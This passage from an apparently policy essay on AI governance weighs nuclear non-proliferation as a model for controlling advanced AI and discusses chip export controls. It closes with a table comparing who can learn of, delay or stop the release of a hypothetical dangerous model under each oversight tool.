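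International control would share the veto most widely but is the hardest to arrange. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection while the United States kept its bombs, and the United States refused to give them up first. An AI agreement would face the same problem of who gives up an advantage first. Licensed access looks like the best of the four options for the most dangerous models over the next few years, provided that the company, the licensing body and the courts can each check the others. People outside the United States would still have no say in an American licence.

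### How useful is the nuclear comparison?

Altman and other AI leaders have called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants to make sure that nuclear material does not go into bombs. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject that model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. They argue that AI has no real equivalent because smugglers move chips, China may learn to make its own, better methods need fewer chips, and anyone can copy a finished model.

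They also object that AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology has few uses. And a country either has the bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its inventor a lasting lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues had argued the opposite a few months earlier. They compare chips to uranium and want governments to track the most advanced ones, stop smuggling and protect finished models from theft. Klyman and Piliero take a position between the two. They think governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, since the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the necessary computing power. But they also think it is nearly impossible to prevent a model from spreading once it is built.

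The chip trade in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Suspected smuggling continued despite the export controls, as Horowitz and Kahn would expect. But some of the leakage happened because officials chose not to use the controls, which is poor evidence that controls cannot work. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. The department waited until November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

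AI's many uses are a strong objection to licensing all of it, but a much weaker one to rules that apply only above a threshold, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that already set standards for aviation, telecommunications and medicines. That model may be stricter than it sounds, since the American drug regulator, one of their examples, can keep a product off the market.

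Non-proliferation also does not determine who controls the weapons within a nuclear state, a limitation that matters more for the relationship between elites and citizens. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepted five states as nuclear powers and tried to stop others from joining them, but it does not regulate who within those five may order an attack. A similar treaty for AI could succeed in keeping dangerous systems from terrorists and small states and still leave a few presidents and executives free to use them as they liked.

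Nuclear-age agreements about conduct might therefore be a better model for AI than those about possession. Klyman and Piliero cite the 1972 pact between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop their warships manoeuvring dangerously close to each other, and suggest a similar agreement to give notice of AI incidents and large training runs. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Applying that rule to AI would give foreign victims a government to hold responsible, which export controls do not.

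### One release decision

Suppose a company's own tests suggest that its new model can break into well-protected computer systems at hospitals and power grids, and its managers want to release it in four weeks. The table covers each tool separately. Except for those on the company's policy, the accord and European law, the rows describe how a tool would work if legislators adopted it.

| Tool | Who learns of the risk | Who can delay the release | Who can stop it | Who answers afterwards |
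|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Its testers and managers | Managers | Managers or the board | Managers, to the board |
| White House accord | Also the auditor and a board committee | Managers or the board | Managers or the board | The company, to the FTC, if it broke its word |
| EU law | The Commission, if the company reports honestly or an inspection finds it | The company, while the Commission asks questions | The Commission, by restricting or withdrawing the model in Europe | The company, through fines |
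| Required independent audit | An auditor the company did not choose | The auditor, until the tests are complete | The auditor, if release needs its approval | The company and the auditor |
| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Officials, and perhaps the public | Nobody directly | Nobody directly | Managers who hid the risk |
| Separate regulator with licences | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, subject to appeal | The company, and the regulator to the legislature |
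| Liability with compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, by withholding cover | The insurer, if release needs cover | The company, to the people harmed |
| Consent of a second body | That body | Either body | Either body | Both |
| Legislative approval | Legislators, perhaps in closed session | The legislature | The legislature | Legislators, to voters |
| Citizen panel | Its members, and the public if hearings are open | The panel, if release must wait for its report | Officials who promised to follow its advice | The officials who accept or reject it |
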